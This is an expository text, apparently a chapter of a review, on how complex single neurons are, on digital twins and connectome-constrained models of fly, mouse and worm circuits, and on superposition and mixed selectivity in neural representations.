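The size of an imitating network is an awkward measure for comparing cells, because each cell requires a new search. Aizenbud, Yoeli and colleagues, in *What makes human cortical pyramidal neurons functionally complex*, fixed the network instead and measured how badly it did. They trained a temporal convolutional network with three layers of 128 units on each of 24 simulated pyramidal cells, 12 human and 12 rat. PNAS published the study in July 2026. Their functional complexity index is

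index = log₁₀(1000 × (1 − AUC)) / 2.

The index is 0 for an AUC of 0.999 and 1 for an AUC of 0.9, so a cell that is harder to imitate has a higher index. The human cells averaged 0.380 and the rat cells 0.224. In *FCI neuron TCNs*, the data released with the study, the lowest human value is 0.315 and the highest rat value is 0.251, so the two groups do not overlap.

The logarithm makes a small difference in accuracy look large. The averages correspond to AUCs of about 0.994 for human cells and 0.997 for rat cells. All the simulated cells fired once a second, so in each second the network would rank about six silent milliseconds above a typical spike in a human cell, and about three in a rat cell. The same three-layer design had an AUC above 0.99 on all 24 cells.

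Size explains much of the difference. The total surface area of the dendrites accounted for 74% of the variance in the index across the 24 cells, and adding the length of the longest branch between two branching points raised this to 81%. When Aizenbud and colleagues gave every cell rat synapses, the gap between the species narrowed but did not disappear. Human synapses in the model have larger conductances, and their NMDA receptors respond more steeply to voltage. Each property alone raised the index slightly, but together they raised it considerably.

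The evidence about real human synapses is mixed. *High synaptic threshold for dendritic NMDA spike generation* found that human cells produce NMDA spikes less readily than rodent cells, which fits poorly with the idea that these receptors make human cells more complex. The dendrites of all 24 simulated cells also lacked voltage-dependent sodium and calcium channels, so they could not produce the calcium spikes that Gidon and colleagues recorded in human cells. Adding these channels could widen or narrow the gap in complexity between human and rodent cells.

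Aizenbud and colleagues suggest a link between complex neurons and human cognition, and the Hebrew University of Jerusalem titled its press release *The Secret of Human Intelligence May Lie in the Power of a Single Brain Cell*. But the cells received random input and performed no task. The index measures how hard a cell's response is to predict, and a response can be hard to predict without being useful.

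### How much a weighted sum explains

A neuron's response to random input is a poor guide to what it does in an animal, where the inputs have their own rates, rhythms and correlations. Ujfalussy, Makara and colleagues (2018), in *Global and Multiplexed Dendritic Computations under In Vivo-like Conditions*, tried to give realistic input to a simulated pyramidal cell from the upper layers of the mouse visual cortex. They gave the cell more than 600 excitatory and 200 inhibitory synapses and adjusted the input until the voltage in the dendrites resembled recordings from living mice, including plateaus, which are long periods of raised voltage that depend on NMDA receptors.

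They then removed the cell's ability to spike and predicted the voltage at the cell body from the input. A single weighted sum over recent inputs, followed by one nonlinear function for the whole cell, explained about 90% of the variance. A model with 23 nonlinear subunits in six layers, following the shape of the dendrites, explained 91.5%. In a simulated hippocampal pyramidal cell, the simpler model also explained over 90%, but a model with five subunits explained over 95%.

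The weak effect of separate branches seems to contradict the experiments by Polsky and colleagues, in which nearby inputs together produced a response far larger than the sum of their separate responses. Ujfalussy's simulations help explain the discrepancy. They compared three model cells that differed in the strength of their NMDA receptors. When up to 40 neighbouring synapses were active in an otherwise quiet cell, the inputs added more than linearly in one model, linearly in another and less than linearly in the third. Under realistic input, the three responded almost identically. A fourth cell matched one of these three in the simple test but behaved very differently under realistic input, because its NMDA receptors became less responsive with repeated use. An experiment on a quiet slice therefore measures something a branch can do, but the result may have little bearing on how the branch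 responds when hundreds of synapses are active.

Under realistic input, dendritic channels still made the effect of each excitatory input larger and longer, which changed the weights in the sum. Splitting each input into a fast and a slow channel, with separate nonlinear functions, improved the prediction more than increasing the number of subunits from 1 to 23. Even when one unit describes a neuron well, the unit's weights over time may depend on what the dendrites do.

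A model that explains 90% of the variance in a neuron's voltage may still mispredict its spikes. If the voltage varies with a standard deviation of 4 mV, as it did across trials in some of the cat cells, the unexplained 10% leaves a typical error of about 1.3 mV. A difference of that size can determine whether a cell near its threshold fires. The extra subunits helped most with large rises in voltage, which are the most likely to cause spikes.

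Bast, Fruengel and colleagues (2024), in *Network-neuron interactions underlying sensory responses of layer 5 pyramidal tract neurons*, did predict spikes, in the same broad type of cell that Beniaguev and colleagues had imitated with seven layers. They simulated the input that such a cell receives when something moves one whisker of an anaesthetised rat. Their reduced model works in three steps:

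1. Add up the active synapses, with weights that depend on whether each is excitatory or inhibitory, how far it is from the cell body and how long ago it was active.
2. Subtract a penalty if the cell has just fired.
3. Pass the total through one rising curve to get the probability of a spike.

This is an artificial unit with a memory. The weights are close to zero for synapses more than 500 micrometres from the cell body. Excitatory inputs count most about 4 ms before the spike, and inhibitory ones about 9 ms before. In the first cell studied, the sum alone gave an AUC of 0.949 at the peak of the response, and the penalty raised it to 0.990. The seven-layer network had a similar AUC, but over a much wider range of inputs.

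In 96.7% of trials, the model correctly predicted whether that cell would spike within 25 ms of the touch. The often-quoted 97% comes from this result, which was the best among seven simulated cells. The average was 90.9% and the lowest was 85.0%.

The simple model succeeded even though the dendrites were active. Calcium spikes occurred in 18% of Bast and colleagues' trials, and the model predicted the output about equally well with and without them. Removing NMDA receptors made the cell less responsive and changed the best weights, which then gave distant synapses less influence and covered a shorter window of time. It also raised the AUC to almost exactly 1. So the receptors have some effects that a weighted sum misses, but under this condition the weights can account for most of what they do.

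Bast and colleagues don't expect such a simple description to hold in general. Their model cannot account for bursts, in which a cell fires several spikes in quick succession, and these cells burst more often in awake rats.

### Dendrites in behaving animals

TwinProp and the reduced whisker models can both be right, because the range of computations a neuron could perform with suitable synapses and inputs (its capacity) is different from what it computes with the synapses and inputs it has in the animal (its use). Lynn found that a logistic unit accounts for about 90% of a neuron's variability in mice. This result concerns use, although his method could not identify the neuron's true inputs.

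Recordings from dendrites in moving animals give more direct evidence. Most studies that track calcium in the dendrites of behaving rodents have found that dendritic activity closely follows activity in the cell body, according to the review *The dendritic engram*. That fits a neuron acting as one unit, but it's weak evidence for this view because spikes also travel back from the cell body into the dendrites. Dendrites could help produce a spike and then become active along with the rest of the cell.

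In July 2026, Attila Losonczy's group reported in Science that some dendrites do act separately. According to Scientific American's *Neuroscientists have vastly underestimated brain cells’ computing power*, they recorded voltage from several parts of individual hippocampal neurons while mice searched virtual environments for rewards. In familiar places, the dendrites' activity generally matched the cell body's. When the researchers moved the reward, the cell body adjusted quickly, while certain dendrites kept traces of their earlier activity. In a new environment, some dendrites began to represent the new location first, and the cell body did so only after repeated exploration.

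This is good evidence that dendrites can carry information that the cell body's activity does not show. It's less clear that they perform anything like parity or image classification. A branch could change before the cell body because its own synapses changed first. To test whether the branch causes the cell body's later change, researchers would need to silence the branch during exploration and check whether the cell body still changes.

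Other experiments in living animals show dendrites combining inputs from separate pathways that arrive together. *Can NMDA Spikes Dictate Computations of Local Networks and Behavior?*, a review, argues that the resulting NMDA spikes may strengthen the synapses involved. If so, dendrites could matter a lot for what a neuron learns, even where they help little in predicting its next spike. That would also fit Losonczy's results, where the differences appeared mainly when the animal had something new to learn.

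### When a model can leave out the dendrites

A modeller may treat a neuron as a single unit if giving it separate branches would not change the answer to the question being studied. To check this, the modeller can fit two models to the same neuron under the conditions the question concerns. The first takes a weighted sum of recent inputs, subtracts a penalty for recent spikes, and passes the result through one output curve. The second adds nonlinear branches. If the branches improve predictions on new data by less than the size of the effect being studied, the modeller can leave them out.

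The comparison has to use the output the modeller wants to predict. Ujfalussy's single sum adequately predicts the average voltage of a cell in the visual cortex, but it may not capture the timing of every spike. Bast's model adequately predicts whether a cell in an anaesthetised rat responds to a touch, but not bursts in an awake rat. A good result also holds only under the conditions tested, so the modeller has to repeat the comparison if an experiment blocks NMDA receptors or makes the inputs on one branch fire together.

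Any model of how a neuron learns should include its branches, at least until someone shows that they don't affect learning, because fitting a neuron's present responses doesn't show how its synapses will change. For most real neurons, nobody can yet record enough of the input to do the check directly, so the modeller has to run it on a detailed simulation and confirm in an animal at least one prediction on which the two models disagree.

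## Building an artificial network that stands in for a brain circuit

To study a whole circuit rather than a single neuron, researchers build a stand-in network, an artificial network that behaves like the circuit. They can record from this network and take it apart instead of the circuit. To build the network, they can train it on a task the animal performs, fit it to recordings of the animal's neurons, or copy its connections from a connectome, a map of how neurons are connected.

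| Route | Data needed | What the data fix | What stays free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train on a task | Material for the task, with recordings only for the comparison afterwards | What the network achieves | The wiring, and which unit corresponds to which neuron |
| Fit to recordings | Responses of thousands of neurons to many stimuli | How each recorded neuron responds | The wiring, and everything about unrecorded neurons |
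| Start from a connectome | A traced map, plus a task or some recordings | Which neurons connect, and by how many synapses | The strength of a synapse, the properties of each cell, and signals that bypass synapses |

Researchers also combine these approaches. One model of the fly's visual system takes its connections from a wiring map and gets its remaining parameters from training on a task.

### Training on a task

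In 2014, Daniel Yamins, James DiCarlo and colleagues optimised networks to recognise objects in images, then compared them with recordings from the visual cortex of monkeys. Networks that recognised objects better also predicted the neurons' responses better, although they had not been trained on any recordings. Much of the evidence that brains and networks converge on similar solutions comes from later comparisons of this kind.

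This route needs little data from the animal, but it reveals little about particular neurons. Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, call the match between network and brain coarse because it links whole layers to whole brain regions. So a researcher who silences one unit in the network and sees an effect doesn't know which neuron to silence in the animal.

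The researcher also has to guess what the circuit is for. Recognising objects is a reasonable guess for the later visual areas of a monkey, but it's less obvious what a mouse's visual cortex does. In mice, networks fitted to recordings now outperform networks trained on tasks. *Predicting Single Neuron Responses of the Primary Visual Cortex* cites a study in which starting from a network pretrained on other vision tasks helped little.

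### A digital twin of the mouse visual cortex

A digital twin is an artificial network fitted to recordings of neurons, which predicts how each recorded neuron will respond to new stimuli. Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, built one for the mouse visual cortex with Andreas Tolias of Stanford. They recorded about 135,000 neurons in 14 awake mice, using a protein that glows when calcium enters an active cell. The mice watched videos and could walk on a treadmill as they did so. Bai (2025), in *AI models of the brain could serve as ‘digital twins’ in research*, reports that the videos included action films such as *Mad Max* because mice see little detail but respond strongly to movement.

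The network has four parts:

1. The perspective module uses eye tracking to work out how the screen looked from the mouse's position.
2. The modulation module turns running speed and pupil size into signals about the mouse's state.
3. The core turns the video and those signals into a set of features at each location. It combines convolutional layers, which apply the same weights at every position, with a recurrent part that remembers earlier frames.
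4. The readout picks one location for each neuron and predicts its activity from a weighted sum of the 512 features there.

Each neuron therefore has only 514 numbers of its own, two for the location and 512 weights, so most of the network can be reused in another animal. Wang and colleagues trained one core on more than 900 minutes of recordings from eight mice, covering about 66,000 neurons in six visual areas. They then kept it fixed and fitted only the other three modules to four new mice. For comparison, they trained complete networks on each new mouse alone.

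They measured accuracy as the correlation between predicted and recorded responses, divided by the highest correlation that noise in the recordings allows. A perfect model scores 1. The square of the score is roughly the share of predictable variance that the model explains, so a score of 0.65 corresponds to about 42%.

| Test on the new mice | Recording needed with the shared core | Recording needed without it |
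|---|---|---|
| Median above 0.65 on new natural videos | Under 30 minutes | Over 60 minutes |
| Median above 0.55 on drifting striped patches | 16 minutes | Over an hour |

The striped patches are a harder test because the network had learned only from natural videos. The shared core also improved predictions for still photographs, flashing dots, moving noise and fields of moving dots. For about 30,000 neurons, Wang and colleagues compared the stripe angle each neuron preferred with the angle its twin preferred. The median difference was 4 degrees for the 11% of neurons with the strongest preferences, and 7 degrees for the 43% with at least moderate ones.

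Most of the improvement came from more data. On the recordings used to test the previous best model, the new design was 25 to 46% more accurate. Removing the perspective module lowered accuracy by only 2.3%, and removing the modulation module lowered it by 2.8%.

The twin is also useful when recording time is short. In a project called MICrONS, researchers recorded one mouse in sessions averaging 42 minutes, then sliced its visual cortex and traced the wiring. The shared core raised the median accuracy for these sessions from 0.48–0.65 to 0.58–0.76. Researchers can still run experiments on this mouse's twin, and they have used it to study which neurons connect.

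The twin has limits as a stand-in for a circuit. The recorded neurons are outputs of the network and don't connect to one another, so silencing one of them in the twin changes nothing else. A researcher can silence a unit in the core, but that unit doesn't correspond to any neuron. Most of the recordings captured about six images a second, so the twin cannot predict the timing of individual spikes. All the recorded neurons were excitatory, which leaves out the inhibitory cells that a mechanism may depend on. *Partial Observation Can Induce Mechanistic Mismatches in Data-Constrained RNNs* shows that fitting a network to only some of a simulated circuit's neurons can produce the wrong mechanism.

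A smaller network may be easier to interpret. *A simplified minimodel of visual cortical neurons* uses a few convolutional layers and a readout to fit the responses of 14,504 neurons from the primary visual cortex of six mice. But the model predicts responses to still images, which is easier than predicting a moving animal's responses to video.

### A fly's visual system built from its wiring

In the fly model of Lappalainen and colleagues, every unit stands for a particular neuron. It covers the motion pathways of the optic lobe, the part of the brain just behind the fly's eye. Many neurons there don't spike. They release neurotransmitter in amounts that depend on their voltage, and the model uses a ReLU for this step. A neuron's voltage V follows

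τ dV/dt = −V + V₀ + w₁·max(0, V₁) + w₂·max(0, V₂) + …

where V₀ is its resting level, V₁ and V₂ are the voltages of neurons that connect to it, and τ is the time constant, as in the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. Light adds a further input to the photoreceptors. If the inputs hold steady, the voltage settles at V₀ plus the weighted sum, so the neuron's release is exactly the output of a ReLU with bias V₀.

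Most of these neurons are small enough to treat as point neurons. The exception is CT1, a huge cell that spans the optic lobe. Its parts are electrically separate, so the modellers gave each part its own unit.

They built and tested the model in six steps:

1. They joined two partial maps, containing 1,801 traced neurons, into one pattern of connections among 64 cell types. They repeated this pattern across 721 columns, which correspond to the facets of the eye. The result has 45,669 neurons and 1,513,231 connections.
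2. They set each weight to the number of synapses, times a sign, times the strength of one synapse. The number came from the map. The sign came from measurements of which neurotransmitters and receptors the cells produce.
3. They assumed that all neurons of a type share a time constant and a resting level, and that synapses between the same two types are equally strong. This left 734 unknown values, about 130 for the cells and 600 for the connections.
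4. They showed the model video clips and trained it to estimate the motion at each point in the image. A small second network read the estimate from the model's activity. It saw only the present moment, so the fly model itself had to detect the motion.
5. They trained 50 versions, which ended up with different values.
6. They showed the ten best versions the stimuli from published experiments and compared the responses with the results of 26 studies.

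Under the third step, five synapses from one cell type to another count for exactly half as much as ten between the same types. The step also keeps the number of unknowns small for so large a network, because the roughly 700 neurons of each cell type share the same values.

The models were trained without any recordings, yet they predicted many of the published results. Some cells respond to light getting brighter and others to light getting darker. The median prediction of the ten models was right for all 32 cell types whose preference was known, and the best single model was right for 30. The models also identified the T4 and T5 cells, the first in the pathway to respond to a particular direction of motion, and correctly predicted that the main inputs to these cells have no preferred direction.

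The trained network detects motion in much the same way as the real circuit. A T4 cell that prefers upward motion receives fast excitation from the centre of its receptive field and delayed inhibition from just above. An edge moving up reaches the centre first, and the cell responds before the inhibition arrives. An edge moving down reaches the upper point first, so the delayed inhibition arrives along with the excitation and cancels much of it. Experiments had already found this arrangement. The model also predicts that T4 cells that prefer the same direction excite one another, which strengthens the response when a large part of the scene moves together.

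The network clearly predicts the wrong response for at least one cell type, Tm4. It also predicts that another type, TmY3, detects motion without input from T4 or T5, which would mean that the fly has a second motion pathway. An experiment could test this prediction.

### How much came from the map and how much from training

Lappalainen and colleagues repeated the work with parts of the information missing:

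| Version of the model | Brighter or darker | Whether a cell prefers a direction | Which direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| Complete wiring, random strengths and cell properties | Correct | Poor | Poor |
| Connections from the map, synapse numbers learned | Correct | Correct | Poor |

Training therefore contributed little to the 32 correct answers. A network with random strengths also got them right, as long as it had the right signs, and the signs came from gene expression rather than from the map. The results on motion are better evidence for the method because they required both the map and the task.

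The map and the task together did not single out one mechanism. For the upward-preferring T4 cells, the 50 versions fell into three groups. One preferred upward motion, with an average task error of 5.297, one preferred downward motion (5.316), and one had no preference (5.357). The correct, upward-preferring group had the lowest error, but it was less than half a percent below that of the downward-preferring group. In the downward-preferring group, two of T4's inhibitory inputs, Mi4 and Mi9, had also swapped their preferences for brighter and darker light. Recording from T4 alone would be enough to reject the wrong versions, which would also correct the predictions for Mi4 and Mi9.

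Lappalainen and colleagues tested when the method should work by trying it on artificial networks that classify handwritten digits. They gave a new network the original's connections but not their strengths, trained it on the same task, and compared the activity of matching units. The median correlation was 0.85 when the networks had 10% of the possible connections and 0.38 when they had 80%, because more unknown strengths allow more solutions. Adding noisy estimates of the strengths raised the median correlation above 0.9 in every case. The fly model falls between having no information about strengths and having estimates of them all, since the number of synapses gives relative strengths within each pair of cell types.

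The fly's motion pathway is probably a favourable case for this approach. Its columns repeat, its cells fall into clear types, and researchers already knew what it computes. When the model treated all excitatory cells as one type and all inhibitory cells as another, its predictions were about as bad as with random values. The model leaves out electrical synapses and neuromodulators, so it can't show how the circuit changes with the fly's state.

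### Flies with bodies

More complete maps have since made larger models possible. A connectome of a female fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons, appeared in 2024. In September 2026, researchers published one of a male fly's whole central nervous system, including the nerve cord that controls the legs.

At the Society for Neuroscience meeting in November 2026, Mason McGill, who worked on the visual model, presented a model that joins the nerve cord to a simulated body. According to the news report *科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动* (许, 2026), the team connected each of 96 leg muscles to the motor neurons that contract it, and thousands of bristles and other sensors to the matching sensory neurons. When they prompted the simulated fly to walk left or right, neurons running from the brain to the nerve cord showed activity similar to that in living flies. Activating those neurons while the fly walked forwards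 made it turn.

Realistic walking alone is weak evidence that a simulated fly resembles the real animal. In *The digital sphinx* (2026), Tuthill, Bingni Brunton and two others connected a worm's wiring to a fly's body and trained an artificial network to translate the activity of the worm's motor neurons into leg movements. The result walked very much like a fly. The evidence for McGill's model is better, because its connections to the muscles come from anatomy and the team compared its neurons with recordings.

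Public enthusiasm for the male connectome also led people to make videos of virtual flies playing computer games. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, found that most of these demonstrations don't run the full path from the senses to movement. The maker of one said that its virtual fly had learned a single music track and didn't work on others. In some projects, a flexible trained network produces most of the behavior, so the fly's wiring hardly affects the result.

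Many simulations of the whole fly start from the method that Philip Shiu and colleagues published in 2024. They gave every neuron the same leaky integrate-and-fire properties. They set the strength of each connection to its number of synapses, positive if excitatory and negative if inhibitory, multiplied by one constant for the entire brain. Even with these simplifications, the model reproduced some simple feeding responses to sugar.

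Computing power is no longer the main obstacle. *Fly Rig Anatomy* (2026) describes a hobby project that runs all 166,700 neurons of the male map faster than real time on a gaming graphics card. But the project uses Shiu's uniform values, and nobody has measured the real values for most of the neurons.

### What a wiring diagram leaves open

In 2012, the neuroscientists Sebastian Seung and Anthony Movshon debated at Columbia University how useful connectomes would be, as The Transmitter's *Connectomics 2.0* recounts. Seung expected them to reveal the brain's computations, and Movshon answered that the relationship between wiring and function is not that simple. Seung has since made specific predictions from wiring alone. His *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram* (2024) concludes that six cell types in the fly's optic lobe help detect the shapes of objects by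 responding to the orientation of edges. *Linking structure and function* (2025) also holds that researchers can already use fly wiring maps to predict function from structure.

The table shows which properties of a circuit a connectome supplies, and where the fly model gets the rest.

| Property | In the connectome? | Source in the fly visual model |
|---|---|---|
| Which neurons connect | Yes | Map |
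| Number of synapses | Yes | Map |
| Excitatory or inhibitory | Often unclear | Gene expression |
| Strength of one synapse | No | Training |
| Time constant and resting level | No | Training |
| Electrical synapses | In some maps | Left out |
| Neuromodulators | No | Left out |

Two circuits with the same connectome can behave very differently depending on the missing synapse strengths. Suppose two neurons excite each other through ten synapses each way, follow the equation of the fly model with a resting level of zero and a time constant of 20 ms, and start out equally active. If each synapse has a strength of 0.05, each neuron receives half the other's activity as input, and the activity falls to 8% of its starting value within 100 ms. At a strength of 0.1, the input to each neuron exactly offsets its decay, so the pair holds its activity like a memory. At 0.12, the activity grows to 2.7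 times its starting value in 100 ms.

A recording of either neuron would show which circuit it is, and therefore what the other neuron does. Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025), in *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, worked out how far this idea extends. They treated one network as the "brain" and gave a second network the same connections, but not the same properties for individual neurons, such as biases and gains. They then adjusted the second network until it matched the activity of a few neurons in the first, and checked whether it also predicted the activity of the others. Two of their test networks used real fly wiring, one from the larva's movement circuits and one from the adult's internal compass.

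Recording a small number of neurons was enough to predict the activity of the rest well above chance. The number needed depended on the dimensionality of the activity, meaning the number of independent patterns needed to describe it, and not on the size of the network. If a thousand neurons always rise and fall together, their activity has one dimension. The method failed without the connectome. Researchers can also use the theory to help choose which neurons to record first.

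*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) estimates that neural activity has about 30 dimensions in the worm *C. elegans*, hundreds in the zebrafish, and between 10,000 and a million in the mouse. These estimates are rough, since they rise as researchers record more neurons. If the number of neurons to record is roughly the same as the number of dimensions, a few dozen might be enough for a worm, while a mouse could need at least tens of thousands.

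Researchers have so far used the mouse's wiring more loosely. *Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks Bridges the Gap* describes networks whose starting weights and layout came from nearly 12,000 neurons in the MICrONS mouse. These networks did better on decision-making tasks than networks without these constraints, but this doesn't show that they make decisions the way a mouse does.

A model can also leave open which neurons matter. *ApproxBrain* (2026) searched a connectome-constrained model for small sets of neurons that could still perform its task. It found only one set, of about 150 neurons, under a strict limit on lost performance, but at least three different sets when the allowed loss was doubled.

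Beiran and Litwin-Kumar's result assumes that the connectome contains every connection and its strength. The worm is the best animal for checking this assumption, because researchers have known most of its wiring for 40 years.

### The worm with a map and no simulation

The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and researchers can identify each one from one animal to the next. A team led by John White published its wiring in 1986, although *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* notes that a large gap remained in the nerve cord along the belly. The OpenWorm project later combined the wiring with a simulated body and muscles, but no simulation reproduces the animal's whole nervous system and behaviour. *The time is ripe to reverse engineer an entire nervous system* (Haspel, Baker and colleagues, 2023) attributes this to a lack of suitable data. It quotes the neuroscientists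 Cornelia Bargmann and Eve Marder, who doubted that anyone could go "from the wiring diagram to the dynamics of even two neurons".

Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, measured how signals travel through the worm's head. They engineered worms whose neurons respond to light and glow when active. Every 30 seconds, they activated one neuron for up to half a second and recorded the others. Across 113 worms, they covered 23,433 pairs of neurons, 66% of all possible pairs in the head. In 1,310 of the measured pairs, about 6%, the second neuron responded reliably enough to pass a strict statistical test.

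They then simulated the same experiment from the connectome, setting each connection's strength from its number of synapses and its sign from gene expression. The simulation included indirect routes through other neurons. Pairs with large predicted responses tended to have larger measured ones. But over all pairs, the agreement was so poor that R² was below zero, meaning that predicting the average response every time would have been more accurate. Fitting the strengths and signs to the measurements, without adding any connections, improved the match, but it was still poor.

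Some of the missing signals don't travel through synapses. Neurons can release small proteins called neuropeptides, which drift through the surrounding fluid to other cells. A neuron called RID excited three types of neuron to which it has only weak, indirect connections. In mutant worms that release few neuropeptides, those responses shrank or disappeared. Randi and colleagues found 53 pairs of neurons that seem to communicate only outside synapses, often as fast as pairs with ordinary connections.

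Even a perfect record of the synapses would miss the connections between these pairs. The problem may be smaller in large brains, where neuropeptides have further to drift.

The measurements have their own weaknesses. The worms were immobilised, and the engineered strain crawls at less than a quarter of normal speed. Responses also varied between trials and animals. The poor R² depends partly on what the simulation assumed about each neuron, but two results don't depend on the simulation at all, namely that RID affects neurons it barely connects to and that many pairs of neurons with a direct synapse showed no response.

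Other tests of the worm's wiring have also been disappointing. *Benchmarking the Connectomes of Caenorhabditis elegans within the Reservoir Computing Framework* (Nichele, 2026) used the wiring as a fixed network and trained only the connections that read its output. Randomly rewired networks of the same size often did better on the chosen tasks. This is only weak evidence about the worm, because the tasks were benchmarks and the results depended heavily on how the network was set up.

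Models of part of the worm have been more successful. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* covers a core group of neurons involved in crawling forwards and backwards. The researchers stimulated each simulated neuron in turn to produce a map they could compare with the one from Randi and colleagues.

A model of 45,669 fly neurons works better than a model of 302 worm neurons, despite being much larger. One reason is that each of the fly's cell types has about 700 members in the model, whereas a worm's types typically consist of one neuron on the left and one on the right. Sharing values within a type therefore reduces the number of values to fit much less in the worm model. The fly model also has one well-defined task, while the worm's neurons handle everything the animal does.

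### Measuring every neuron in the worm

Haspel and colleagues, who include Konrad Kording, propose to measure what the connectome leaves out. They want the input-output function of every neuron and muscle cell, meaning a rule that gives its activity from the recent activity of all the cells that affect it. Such a rule would include neuropeptides and other signals outside synapses. One version of their plan runs as follows:

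1. Breed worms in which each neuron has a 1 in 150 chance of responding to light, so that a typical worm has about two such neurons.
2. Use an automated system to place paralysed worms under a microscope, ten at a time. Flash a light and record all the neurons about ten times a second.
3. Identify every neuron by a colour code built into the worms.
4. Fit the input-output functions to the combined data from many worms.
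5. Join the functions to a simulated body and surroundings, and check whether the result crawls, feeds and lays eggs as real worms do, with the same variation between individuals.

The plan is to stimulate neurons in combination, because their combined effect may differ from the sum of their separate effects. Randi and colleagues activated one neuron at a time. That method could not identify a neuron that computes XOR, because such a neuron fires when either of its two inputs is active alone but stays silent when both are active.

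Haspel and colleagues estimate that one setup could test about 50,000 worms a year, which they consider clearly enough to measure the effect of stimulating each of the roughly 90,000 pairs of neurons. But the worm's 302 neurons form about 4.5 million groups of three, so the fitted functions would have to predict the effects of most larger combinations from a small sample. That will work only if neurons combine their inputs in fairly regular ways. The first version of the plan also leaves out learning, because learning takes longer than the recordings last.

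The same approach would not work for a whole fly, whose brain has about 19 billion ordered pairs of neurons. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* proposes using the connectome to choose which effects to measure. In its model, activity stays mostly within small, independent groups of neurons, so researchers could study one group at a time. Researchers have yet to test whether real fly brains behave this way, and the worm's neuropeptides are a reason for caution.

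Haspel and colleagues regard a complete worm simulation as a platform on which researchers could change any neuron or connection and work out what it contributes, though the simulation would not itself be an explanation.

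## Choosing what to read: single neurons, directions or populations

Once researchers have built a good stand-in network, they still have to work out how it computes and where to look for its features. A feature may be in the activity of one neuron, in a direction (a weighted combination of many neurons' activity), or only in how activity changes over time. Even a circuit of 100 neurons has an unlimited number of directions to examine, and an experimenter can silence one neuron much more easily than one direction.

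Brains seem to use all three. Each grid cell in the entorhinal cortex fires at places that form a regular hexagonal lattice, so a single cell carries information about where the animal is. *Factorized visual representations in the primate visual system and deep neural networks* describes a code based on directions, in which the activity of many neurons keeps an object's identity separate from other details of the scene. A rhythm is a feature that exists only over time, because activity at one moment doesn't reveal its speed.

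Researchers who study the whole population still have to choose which patterns of activity to read. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) warn that artificial networks may represent simple features more strongly and consistently than complex ones. An analysis that picks out the strongest patterns may therefore miss a complex feature that is just as important to the network.

### Superposition and mixed selectivity

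In superposition, a network represents more features than it has units, which works if few features are present at once. Suppose two units represent three features as directions 120 degrees apart: A is (1, 0), B is (−0.5, 0.87) and C is (−0.5, −0.87). Reading a feature means multiplying each unit's output by the feature's coordinate for that unit, adding the results, and replacing a negative total with zero, as a ReLU would.

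| Features present | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Reading of A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.87 | 0, 1, 0 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.87 | 0, 0, 1 |
| A and B | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

A feature that appears alone is recovered perfectly, two that appear together are each recovered at half strength, and three together cancel out. Unit 1 responds to all three features, so its activity alone would be hard to interpret. A real neuron could represent the negative values only by firing below a baseline rate.

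Neuroscientists say that a neuron has mixed selectivity if it responds to a combination of variables, such as an animal's position and speed. Superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units, always produces some mixed selectivity, because at least one unit has to respond to several features. But neurons can also have mixed selectivity when there are enough units for every feature. Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues (2022), in *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints*, give the example of the fruit fly's mushroom body, where a large set of cells mixes its inputs almost at random and has about ten times as many dimensions as those inputs.

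The usual explanation for mixed selectivity in the brain is that it helps later neurons compute. For example, a neuron that fires only when two inputs are both active lets a later neuron compute XOR with a weighted sum. In this case the mixing is part of the computation, so "unmixing" the neurons would remove a step that the circuit needs.

### Why a floor at zero favours one factor per neuron

Neither a firing rate nor the output of a ReLU can fall below zero. Whittington and colleagues proved that this limit, combined with a penalty on activity, favours neurons that each respond to a single factor (a property of the task that varies independently of the others).

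In a simple example, two neurons have to represent two independent factors, a and b, each spread evenly between −1 and 1. The penalty is the average of each neuron's squared firing rate, summed over both neurons.

1. If each neuron follows one factor, it needs an offset of 1 to keep its rate from going negative. The rates are a + 1 and b + 1.
2. The average of a² is 1/3, and the offset adds 1. Each neuron costs 4/3, and the pair costs 2.67.
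3. If the neurons mix the factors at 45 degrees, they follow (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2. The average squares are still 1/3, but a + b can be as low as −2, so each neuron needs an offset of 2/√2, or 1.41.
4. The offset adds 2 to each neuron's cost, and the pair costs 4.67.

Both pairs carry the same information. If rates could be negative, neither pair would need an offset, and both would have a cost of 0.67. Because rates can't go below zero, mixing at an angle θ between 0 and 90 degrees has a cost of 2.67 + 2 sin 2θ, so even 10 degrees of mixing raises the cost from 2.67 to 3.35.

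Neither neuron uses the flat part of the ReLU in this example. The argument depends only on outputs never being negative, and a firing rate can't be negative, whatever the cell's branches do. This is probably the most reliable resemblance between neurons and ReLUs.

The proof assumes that activity is a linear function of the factors. Whittington and colleagues left this out of the published version of one theorem and have since corrected it. In simulations, they trained networks to turn one linear mixture of six independent factors into another, so neither the input nor the target output represented the factors separately. The hidden units still separated the factors, but only if their activity could not be negative and training penalized both activity and weights. A penalty that made activity sparse did not separate the factors. When the input was a nonlinear mixture, the factors stayed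 mixed in the early layers and were separated in the later ones, so single units should be easier to read near a network's output.

They also trained a network to keep track of its own position and of objects whose positions changed between environments. With ReLUs, some units resembled grid cells and ignored the objects, while others responded at a particular distance and direction from an object, as real object-vector cells do. Without ReLUs, every unit had a shapeless pattern with many peaks.

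### When mixing is cheaper

The result reverses if the factors never take extreme values together. Suppose only combinations with |a| + |b| of at most 1 can occur, all equally often. The average of a² falls to 1/6. Each factor can still reach −1, so separate neurons still need an offset of 1, and the pair's average squared activity totals 2 × (1/6 + 1) = 2.33. But a + b never falls below −1, so mixed neurons need an offset of 0.71, and their total is 2 × (1/6 + 1/2) = 1.33.

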